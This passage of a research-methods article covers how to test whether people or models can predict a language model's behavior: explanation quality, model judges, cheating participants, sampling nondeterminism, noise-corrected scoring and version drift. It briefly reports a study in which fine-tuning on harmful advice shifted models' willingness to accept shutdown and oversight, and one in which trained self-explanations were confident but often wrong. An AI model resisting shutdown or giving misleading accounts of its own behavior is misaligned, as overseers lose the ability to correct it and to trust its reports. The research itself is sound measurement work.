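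Precision was 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained itself afterwards. The paper calls these figures low, but they are hard to judge because no group predicted the answers without seeing an explanation, and the workers could infer an answer for only about 59% of the follow-ups. The paper also doesn't report the base rate of "yes", the number of runs per question, dated model versions, or the total numbers of starting questions and workers.

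As a check, the researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. This shows that a bad explanation can mislead people, but not that people learned much about the model from the normal explanations, because someone who ignored every explanation and gave the true answers might also have scored well. A sturdier finding is that people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although raters agreed with each other moderately (0.38). Readers evidently can't tell which explanations will help them predict the model by how plausible they sound.

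Some follow-ups also test the forecaster's knowledge of the world. One worked example in the prompt for writing follow-ups starts with the question of whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The model answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1. The follow-up is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill, and the expected prediction is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about a gram. The explanation doesn't mention dollar bills, so a forecaster has to know what one weighs and assume that the model uses the same figure. A wrong prediction could come from a misleading explanation, a forecaster who doesn't know the weight of a dollar bill, or a model that uses the wrong weight.

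The researchers saw the problem but let people use their own knowledge, because checking what the model knows for every follow-up would take too long. A smaller study could be stricter, either by keeping only follow-ups for which the explanation supplies every necessary fact, or by asking the model and the forecasters about the missing fact in a separate question.

### Explanations that help weak forecasters and mislead strong ones

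Karvonen and colleagues used the same basic test in August 2026 on much more natural material. They ran target models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for odd behavior and tried 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find what caused it. Each item was a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behavior occurred. The claim counted as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed by 15 or less. They left out edits with effects between those thresholds, so the items are probably easier than a random set of edits.

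They then trained two targets, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to explain their own odd behavior, using the investigators' reports as examples. Five other models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted the outcomes for new cases, first from the conversation alone and then with the target's explanation added. Explanations from the untrained targets didn't help. The trained targets' explanations helped the weakest forecasters and made the strongest ones worse.

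The trained explanations were specific and confident, and often wrong. They helped a weak forecaster because it could work out little from the conversation on its own. A strong forecaster already predicted well and sometimes abandoned a correct prediction for a detailed false one. Hong and Roth saw a few volunteers do something similar, dropping a correct guess after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

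The filtered test sets contained 1,497 claims about the smaller target and 1,076 about the larger. About half the claims were true before filtering. All the forecasters were models, so nobody knows whether human novices and experts would differ in the same way. A human study should allow for this, because a benefit to beginners and harm to experts could average to zero. The researcher can measure each forecaster's skill on separate items without explanations and then report the effect of explanations by skill.

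Karvonen and colleagues also gave a strong forecaster three tools that read a model's internal activations and turn them into descriptions or lists of active concepts. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than they were when it read only the conversation. The tools usually detected the prompt feature and the behavior, but almost never the causal connection between them.

### Knowing the model or knowing the answer

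Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 yes/no questions correctly. Ann knows the subject and predicts the true answer every time, so she scores 80%. Ben predicts 144 of the model's 160 correct answers and 20 of its 40 mistakes, so he scores 82%. Their scores are nearly equal, even though Ben foresees half of the model's mistakes and Ann foresees none. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They need both figures, because someone who always predicts a mistake would score 100% on the questions the model got wrong.

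When a model usually answers correctly, it is hard to keep forecasters from benefiting from knowing the right answer themselves. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues planted hints in exam questions and asked forecasters whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. They would have preferred questions that the model got wrong with or without the hint, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B rarely gave a consistently wrong answer over 10 runs, and when it did, the answer key often seemed to be at fault. They therefore had to include hints that pointed to the correct option, and they suspect that this helped their strongest forecaster.

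Researchers can also ask forecasters for their own answers to the same questions. A forecaster whose predictions nearly always match their own answers is probably projecting. Researchers can score these answers as though they were predictions. If the forecaster's actual predictions score higher, the difference is better evidence of insight into the model than their accuracy alone. This works for preferences too. Half the forecasters should give their own answers after predicting, because answering first may influence their predictions.

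Explanations need the same scrutiny, since they can teach forecasters about the subject as well as about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested this with GPT-5-mini as the forecaster and 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Reading Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. So most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model's answers.

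In one analysis, Hong and Roth blur the distinction between predicting the model's answer and predicting the correct one. When the model's first answer was wrong, they treat forecasters' repeating it for the follow-up as a bias that explanations should correct. But the forecasters' task is to predict the model, and a model that got the first question wrong may well get the next one wrong too.

### Models in place of people

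Human forecasters are slow and expensive, so many studies replace them with a language model, called a judge. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* supports this practice. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the StrategyQA follow-ups, kappa averaged 0.50 between two people and was 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person.

Hong and Roth's results are much less encouraging. The weaker of their two judges, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the same yes/no prediction as people on 60% of items without explanations and 59% with them. Two forecasters flipping coins would agree on 50%. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with people 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up. On follow-ups that overturned an assumption, both judges agreed with people only about a third of the time without explanations.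 Hong and Roth don't report how often two volunteers agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people.

Here the judge's overall result was wrong, although a judge can disagree with people on single items and still get the overall result right. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, the step-by-step explanations raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 48% to 81%, while people gained one point. Most of the judge's improvement came from abstaining less often, an option the volunteers didn't have. With explanations it guessed on 91% of items instead of 57%, but the accuracy of its guesses rose by only four points. The judge was also given a much larger set of questions, but that is unlikely to explain the 32-point difference between its gain and people's.

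Older evidence also points to a mismatch. When Hase and colleagues acted as forecasters themselves, their model was worse than they were at predicting human answers but better at predicting model outputs. The average difference was about 13 points.

A judge can still help prepare a study by reading explanations without the inputs to find leaks, or by catching follow-ups that make no sense. But to publish a claim about people, a researcher needs people to forecast at least a random subset of the items. The researcher should report these forecasters' accuracy separately from the judge's, and how often they agreed with each other and with the judge.

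### Forecasters who secretly ask a model

Online participants can paste an item into a chatbot and copy its reply. In He and colleagues' study, 11% of participants copied text. This doesn't prove they used a chatbot, since people also copy words to look them up or translate them, but it shows how easily participants can take an item out of the survey.

Asking a different model can also help participants predict the target model's answer, because competent models often give the same answer. The instructions should therefore forbid all AI tools, not just the target model. The survey can record when participants copy, paste or switch to another window, and how long they spend on each item, but these records won't show whether someone typed the question into a phone.

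A few trap items can help identify forecasters who query the target model. These are questions that the target answers consistently but whose answers nobody could reasonably foresee, such as which of eight ordinary names it will give the baker in a short story. Someone guessing at random has a one in eight chance on each item and would get five out of five about once in 33,000 attempts. Some people know that chatbots favor certain names, so the researcher should first try the traps on a supervised group without access to any model. If that group does no better than chance, a forecaster who gets all five right almost certainly queried the target model.

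If the study recorded outputs from an older snapshot of the model, participants who consult today's version will tend to reproduce its new mistakes, which can also expose them. The preregistration should state rules for excluding suspected cheats as well as items. Excluding people merely because they forecast well would remove the best honest forecasters along with the cheats.

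## Recording the model's behavior when its answers vary

The refund shop's log records one decision per request. If the same customer had sent the same message an hour later, the chatbot might have decided differently, and a forecaster who was scored as wrong would have been right. To estimate how much of the forecasters' error comes from this random variation, a researcher has to run the model more than once on at least some items.

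### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the chatbot's next token must be "approve" or "refuse", and "approve" has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability rises to 84%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

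A researcher who sets the temperature to zero to get more consistent outcomes therefore changes what the forecasters are predicting. If the shop runs its chatbot at a temperature of 1, this customer has a 30% chance of being refused, but a study at zero would never record a refusal. The study should use the same settings as the shop.

The temperature setting also has to take effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 repeated the same sequence of actions in more than 99% of runs. The endpoint applied the temperature properly only after the researchers also set top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. The same paper lists results for GPT-5 at temperature zero, but *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a paper on automated grading, reports that the GPT-5 models it used accept nothing below 1. Sending one open-ended prompt twenty times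 before the study starts is a simple way to check what a setting does.

Models that reason before they answer can vary more, because they may write thousands of tokens first, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models four versions each of 60 graduate economics problems and ran every version five times, requesting a temperature of zero throughout. On average, answers changed about twice in every three sets of five runs. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, while reasoning models changed their answers more often.

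### Different answers at temperature zero

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same output for the same prompt every time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, 10 times each on eight tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. A model's accuracy on the same task differed by as much as 15 percentage points between runs. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all 10 runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college math questions. Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, did so on 7% of the college math questions.

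Longer outputs varied more. But when Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs never changed. They suspected that the variation came from providers processing many users' requests together, but they couldn't inspect the providers' systems to check.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines (September 2025), supports that suspicion and explains the mechanism. Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The model's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the server. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied,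 it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. The change also made generation slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

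How much a model's answers vary depends on what the researcher counts as the same outcome. Queens is part of New York City, so anyone who had predicted the city of Feynman's birth would have been right all 1,000 times. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models on identical hardware in two common 16-bit number formats. With Qwen2.5-3B, the text was identical in both formats on only 26% of programming problems, but the code had the same test result on 98%. On math word problems, where a mistake at any step can make the final number wrong, 19% of the same model's answers were right in one format and wrong in the other.

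Other measurements also point to batching as the cause. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, reported up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test. After the team made the calculations independent of the batch, every test gave only one distinct output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch, and the output changed in one of the four, from token 58 onward. The paper notes that a single prompt can't show how often this happens.

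Hardware can also change a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On the 30 competition math problems in AIME'24, a small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, against about 2 for a comparable model that didn't reason first. But 9 points is fewer than three problems on a set this small, and on a set of 500 the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1 point. The variation nearly disappeared when the models ran with 32-bit numbers.

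None of this gives a standard figure for how much a model varies. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sent each of its logic questions twice under the same settings, and GPT-5 gave the same answer 94% of the time. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, GPT-5 graded the homework of 23 students five times and gave only 13% of them the same total mark every time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on single answers from two runs and the second on sums of many marks from five. Researchers therefore have to measure variation on their own items, with their own rule for what counts as the same outcome. They should also report the temperature, top-p and any reasoning setting. If they run the model themselves, they should add the number format, software and hardware.

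### The best score anyone could reach

Let $p$ be the chance of the outcome on an item, meaning the share of runs in which it would occur if the researcher repeated the prompt forever with the same model and settings. If the chatbot would approve a request in 70% of those runs, $p$ is 0.7.

Suppose a forecaster knows $p$ exactly but not how the next run will turn out. Predicting the likelier outcome is the best choice, and it is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Hedging between the two outcomes can only lower the expected score. The accuracy ceiling for a study with $N$ items is the average of these best chances:

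$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i)$$

Probability forecasts have a similar limit. If a forecaster states $q$ and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, the Brier score is $(q-y)^2$. Writing $q-y$ as $(q-p)+(p-y)$ and averaging over runs makes the cross term vanish, because $y$ equals $p$ on average. This leaves

$$E\left[(q-y)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the model's randomness. The expected score is lowest when $q=p$, where it equals $p(1-p)$.

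When $p$ is 0.7, the best possible accuracy is 70%, and the best expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Two runs agree if both approve (0.49) or both refuse (0.09), so they agree 58% of the time. A forecaster who copies one earlier decision is therefore right 58% of the time, 12 points below the best possible accuracy.

Suppose 900 of the shop's requests always get the same decision, and each of the other 100 gets its more common decision 70% of the time. The ceiling on expected accuracy is then (900 + 70)/1,000 = 97%. The forecasters' 89.5% is 7.5 points below that ceiling. The other 3 points are unattainable because the decisions vary.

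A researcher who can afford only two runs per item can still put limits on the ceiling. If $A$ is the share of items on which the two runs agree, and each item has two possible outcomes, then on average

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

and the lowest expected Brier score is $(1-A)/2$. The ceiling equals $A$ if every item is either perfectly stable or a coin flip, and it reaches the upper limit if all items are equally unstable. GPT-5-mini agreed with itself 75.1% of the time in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Assuming two possible answers per question, its ceiling was somewhere between 75% and 85%, so someone who predicted its answers with 75% accuracy might have been doing as well as anyone could. For GPT-5, which agreed with itself 93.7% of the time, the ceiling was between 94% and 97%, and 75% would be a mediocre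 score.

### Scoring against repeated runs

With $n$ runs per item, the researcher can compare a forecast with $\bar{y}$, the share of runs in which the outcome occurred. Averaging reduces the random part of the expected squared error by a factor of $n$:

$$E\left[(q-\bar{y})^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If a forecaster says 0.5 when $p$ is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 against a single run and 0.04 + 0.021 = 0.061 against the average of ten runs. The second error is about a quarter of the first, although the forecast and the model are the same. Squared errors from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable unless the researchers remove the random part, which is 0.21 in the first case and 0.021 in the second.

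They can do that without knowing $p$. The average value of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ over many repetitions is $p(1-p)(n-1)/n$, slightly less than $p(1-p)$, because $\bar{y}$ follows the luck of the particular runs. Dividing it by $n-1$ gives exactly the noise term, so the corrected score is

$$(q-\bar{y})^2 - \frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n-1}$$

On average this equals $(q-p)^2$, the forecaster's own error.

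The corrected score for a single item can be negative. If a forecaster says 0.6 and the chatbot approves in 7 of 10 runs, the raw squared error is 0.01, the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, and the corrected score is −0.013. Replacing negative scores with zero would bias the average upward, because they balance other scores that came out too high. The correction is meant for averages over many items. It needs at least two runs per item, and the runs have to be independent. If the provider stores the first reply and returns it nine more times, the ten runs provide no more information than one.

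Researchers don't need the correction when they compare two groups of forecasters on the same items. The same randomness affects both groups' scores, so it cancels when they subtract one average score from the other.

Researchers who have several runs sometimes score yes-or-no predictions against the majority outcome. If the model approves with probability $p = 0.7$, a prediction of "approve" has an expected accuracy of 90% against the majority of nine runs and 70% against a single run. Customers get single runs, so a study meant to describe their experience should score the prediction against each run separately and average the results.

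Estimating the ceiling from the same runs can cause a similar error. Replacing $p$ with $\bar{y}$ makes the ceiling look too high, since even a fair coin usually doesn't land heads exactly five times in ten. For an item with $p$ = 0.5 and ten runs, the estimated ceiling averages 62%, while the true ceiling is 50%. A more cautious method finds the more common outcome in half of the runs and measures how often it occurs in the other half. This estimate tends to be a little low, so the two estimates together give a useful range.

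### One run, many runs or token probabilities

One run per item is enough to estimate forecasters' average accuracy if there are many items. But it can't show how much of their error is due to chance, and it provides very little information about any single item. If every forecaster predicted an approval and the chatbot refused, they may have misjudged it, or it may approve 70% of the time and have refused on this run by chance.

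Running each item many times gives an estimate of $p$, but a rough one. With ten runs and $p$ = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.7 from 0.5. With 100 runs it is about 0.05, but the runs cost ten times as much, and that money could have paid for more items. Rare outcomes are especially hard to detect. If the chatbot insults one customer in a hundred on a certain prompt, ten runs will contain no insults 90% of the time, and 100 runs will contain none 37% of the time.

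Some providers return the model's probabilities for the next token. If the answer is a single token and comes first, one query gives an estimate of $p$. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes", and check that the probabilities are for the temperature at which the model will run.

These probabilities also fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the log probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the single-letter prompt "x" kept changing over two weeks. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the same effect in four open models by varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The shifts are therefore largest on the items where $p$ matters most to the ceiling, so averaging several queries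 is a sensible precaution. He and colleagues, for example, made 100 probability queries per problem.

The shortcut breaks down for models that reason first. Their chance of approving is an average over all the reasoning they might write:

$$p = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{approve} \mid r)$$

where $r$ stands for one possible reasoning text. A researcher who reads off the probability of the final token sees only $P(\text{approve} \mid r)$ for the text that the model happened to write. If that text ends with "so the policy allows a refund", the probability of "approve" will be close to 1, even if three out of ten reasoning texts would have ended in a refusal.

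Levy and colleagues compared the likelihood of the final answer from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, with how often other runs gave the same answer. The rank correlation was only 0.13. It reached 0.50 on one of their three datasets, which consists of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, so the likelihood can be useful, but a researcher would need repeated runs to find out when to trust it. Repeated runs are therefore the safe method for a reasoning model.

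### Forecasting the variation itself

Levy and colleagues also made this variation the thing to forecast. They ran OLMo-3-7B-Think 10 times per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. A forecaster saw the prompt and one run, including the reasoning, and estimated how likely another run was to give the same answer. They call this rerun consistency. If $c$ of the $n$ usable runs gave the answer that the forecaster saw, the recorded value is

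$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

If the shop's chatbot approves a request in 7 of 10 runs, a forecaster who has seen one of the approvals should give a 6/9 chance that another of those runs has the same answer, and one who has seen a refusal should give 2/9. We subtract 1 from both the number of matching runs and the total to exclude the run the forecaster saw, since it would always match itself.

Levy and colleagues took 1,500 prompts from each of three public datasets, one of factual claims, one of artificial logic puzzles and one of math word problems. They required at least five usable runs per prompt and discarded any prompt with a run that reached the 8,000-token limit, which removed some of the cases where the model reasoned longest. The test covered 225 prompts with five displayed runs each, for a total of 1,125 forecasts.

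In the second task, the forecaster estimated how much removing one piece of the prompt, such as a sentence of evidence, would reduce the rate at which the model gave its original answer. This required another 10 runs for every shortened prompt. For this task, they kept a prompt only if at least 70% of the original runs gave the same answer, and they don't report how many prompts this filter removed. The test covered 281 prompts and 16,320 removable pieces, 72% of them from the logic puzzles. The recorded value can't fall below zero, even if the original answer becomes more common after the removal. Chance can therefore only raise the value for a piece that has no effect, which makes such pieces seem to matter slightly.

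For each task, Levy and colleagues trained a copy of OLMo on runs from thousands of other prompts. They compared these forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same material without this training. They scored the forecasts by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put all cases in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

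| Forecaster | Rerun consistency | Effect of removing a piece |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo | 0.571 [0.476, 0.657] | 0.731 [0.701, 0.756] |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 [0.196, 0.412] | 0.690 [0.650, 0.727] |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 [0.208, 0.398] | 0.672 [0.629, 0.713] |

The trained forecaster's lead on rerun consistency is large but depends heavily on the logic puzzles, where it scored 0.63, GPT-5.4 0.25 and Claude 0.07. On the factual claims, Claude scored slightly higher than the trained forecaster, 0.61 to 0.58. All three scored poorly on the math problems, where the trained forecaster's 0.14 was the highest. The lead on the second task is small but appears in all three datasets. With Qwen3.5-2B as the target model and the math problems left out, the trained forecasters led by more on both tasks, with 0.74 against Claude's 0.27 on rerun consistency and 0.65 against 0.52 on the second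 task.

A human study could use the first task almost unchanged. The researcher would show people one refund decision with the chatbot's reasoning, ask how many of nine further runs would agree, and apply the noise correction to their squared errors. Rank correlation alone would be a poor choice because it ignores how high or low the forecasts are. Someone who rates every decision between 0.90 and 0.95, in the right order, gets a perfect score even if the true values run from 0.2 to 1. Levy and colleagues also don't report the average consistency of the answers or the highest correlation anyone could reach when the recorded values come from about nine runs.

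No people took part, and the two readers can't substitute for them. Hong and Roth found that model judges and volunteers often disagreed about what GPT-4 would answer, and nobody has checked whether people judge rerun consistency as Claude or GPT-5.4 does. The trained forecasters' results still help interpret a poor human score. Their correlation on rerun consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.32 without the reasoning text, so the text contains information about how stable an answer is, and two strong readers missed much of it. If people also predict rerun consistency badly, the model may still be quite predictable to someone who has studied its runs on about 4,000 other prompts, as the trained forecasters had.

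## Handling changes to the model during and after the study

Repeated runs measure how much one version of a model varies, but the developer may replace that version before the study is finished or published. Recruiting forecasters can take weeks, and publishing the results can take a year or more. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks how long software stays supported.

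### What can change under one name

Several parts of a chatbot can change while its name stays the same. The most basic are the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If the refund shop's supplier trains the model further, any decision may change, even on requests unrelated to the new training. The shop can also rewrite the system prompt, perhaps to make the chatbot more generous before Christmas, or add a tool that looks up old orders, so that the chatbot has access to the customer's eleven earlier returns.

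Other changes are harder to notice from outside. To save money, the operator may lower the default reasoning effort, which is how much the model writes to itself before it answers. A safety filter, often a separate program, may start blocking messages that mention a lawyer. A router, which assigns each message to a model, may start sending short requests to a cheaper model, so that forecasters are predicting two models without knowing it.

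Turning a model's reasoning on or off can change its behavior considerably, even when the weights stay the same. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested them on other matters, such as whether they would accept being shut down. With reasoning on, copies whose training advice was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copies behaved worse as the harmful share increased. People who had learned to predict such a model with reasoning on could therefore do badly once it was off.

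### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but not necessarily the filters or other software around the model. Its name usually includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the company can point at a different snapshot at any time. Google Cloud, for example, offers auto-updated aliases that point to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. According to the company blog of ModelsLab, a vendor, Google switched a "-latest" alias from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 6 March 2026, three days before it shut down the older preview. Researchers who sent prompts to that alias both before and after the switch would have recorded outputs from two models under one name.

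Companies announce model retirements on public web pages and by email to active customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists a minimum of 60 days' notice and, for most current models, an earliest possible retirement date about a year after release. Google also publishes retirement dates, but not always with the first announcement. On 6 October 2026, for example, it declared an image model deprecated without giving a shutdown date.

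Recent snapshots have often lasted little more than a year. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* page lists a twelve-month life for gemini-1.5-flash-002, ending in September 2025. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its name and set the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November 2026, after 14 months. OpenAI is giving GPT-5's first snapshot 16 months, though it kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for three years. Retirement dates may also differ by platform, since Anthropic lets Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access for now.

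### The case of GPT-4o

In January 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 people to predict GPT-4o's economic choices. They call the model only "GPT-4o" in both their paper and their account of the preregistration. Three dated snapshots already had that name, and OpenAI has since announced the retirement of all three.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| In the ChatGPT app | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
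| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back after users complained. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again, it made no change to the API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a model. Researchers could therefore still run GPT-4o in the spring of 2026, but forecasters could no longer get to know it in ChatGPT.

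OpenAI also gave only three months' notice for the last two snapshots. It promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gives no reason for the shorter notice in these two cases. A researcher who schedules a re-run assuming six months' notice may be too late.

Anyone who wants to repeat He and colleagues' measurement first has to work out which GPT-4o snapshot they used, because their paper doesn't give its date. The paper does print the prompts and the model's average choice on each of ten problems, so one could put the problems to the August and November snapshots before 14 January 2027 and see whether either reproduces the averages. If neither does, the May snapshot becomes more likely, but it was due to shut down in October.

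### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) is the best-known comparison of two model versions, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 0.1. The eight tasks were recognizing prime numbers, counting "happy" numbers (defined by repeatedly summing the squares of a number's digits), sensitive questions, opinion polls, questions that require several sources, programming, a US medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. Some of GPT-4's results changed greatly between the two versions.

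| GPT-4's result | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Correct on happy numbers (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Gave an opinion (1,506 poll questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Correct on questions requiring several sources | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code passed its tests as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Code passed after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |

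Critics objected that some of these changes were in format rather than ability, and the last two rows support that objection. The June version put marks around its code to display it neatly on a web page, and the testing site couldn't run code that included them. With the marks removed, the June code was better than the March code.

The mathematics results also reflect a real change in behavior, but they are poor evidence that the June version had become worse at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues told both versions to reason step by step, which helped, but the June version had stopped following that instruction. On the prime numbers, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four, enough for little more than "No". When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, March scored 59.6% and June 51.0%, so most of the 33-point drop came from skipping the reasoning.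 On happy numbers without the reasoning, the June version was slightly ahead, 32.0% to 27.0%.

The rule that turns an output into a recorded outcome can fail when an update changes the output's format. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes or no" in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized the first letter. If the shop's researcher uses a program that looks for "approve" in lower case, an update that capitalizes the word will make approvals look like refusals. She should read a sample of raw outputs from each version before concluding that the decisions changed.

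A model's answers can also change while its average score stays nearly the same. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Much of what someone had learned in March about which questions it got right would have been out of date by June.

### Drift since then

Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different dates, so their results don't show that a pinned snapshot changes. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. Kaplan reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI could point that name at updated versions, so this result too is stronger evidence against aliases than against snapshots. Kaplan also mentions a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values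 across released versions of 14 models.

Kaplan's main criticism of these studies is that none reports how small a change it could have detected. He proposes a null test, which compares two samples from the same, unchanged model. The difference should be about zero, and its spread shows how much apparent drift is noise. With 30 questions per trait, each in six wordings, he could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models. He induced those shifts through training, so the results provide little evidence about how often commercial models drift. They do suggest reporting changes separately by type of item, because in a preliminary run the overall score across seven traits didn't move, while the scores for self-interest and for accepting oversight did.

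### Pin, store and run again

The safest target is an open-weight model, because researchers can keep a copy of the weights and no company can retire it. If an outside host runs the model, researchers should report the host and the number format, since hosts sometimes reduce the precision of the weights to save money. For a closed model, they should use a dated snapshot through the API and check its retirement date before recruiting participants. For a study of a consumer app that offers no snapshots, they should collect all the outputs within a day or two and report the dates.

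The researcher should store the full prompt (including the system prompt and any tool descriptions), every setting, the time of each request, the version name that the provider returns and the complete raw output. They should also store the software used to send the prompts, because newer versions can drop settings that the old model still accepts. For example, a script that sets a temperature will fail with Anthropic's newest Python library. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, so a study that used a different temperature can't be repeated on them with its original settings.

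Raw outputs are especially valuable because they are all that remains after a model is shut down. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's community forum was looking for archived outputs of GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, which OpenAI had shut down two years earlier. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, so anyone can still check what GPT-4 wrote in 2023.

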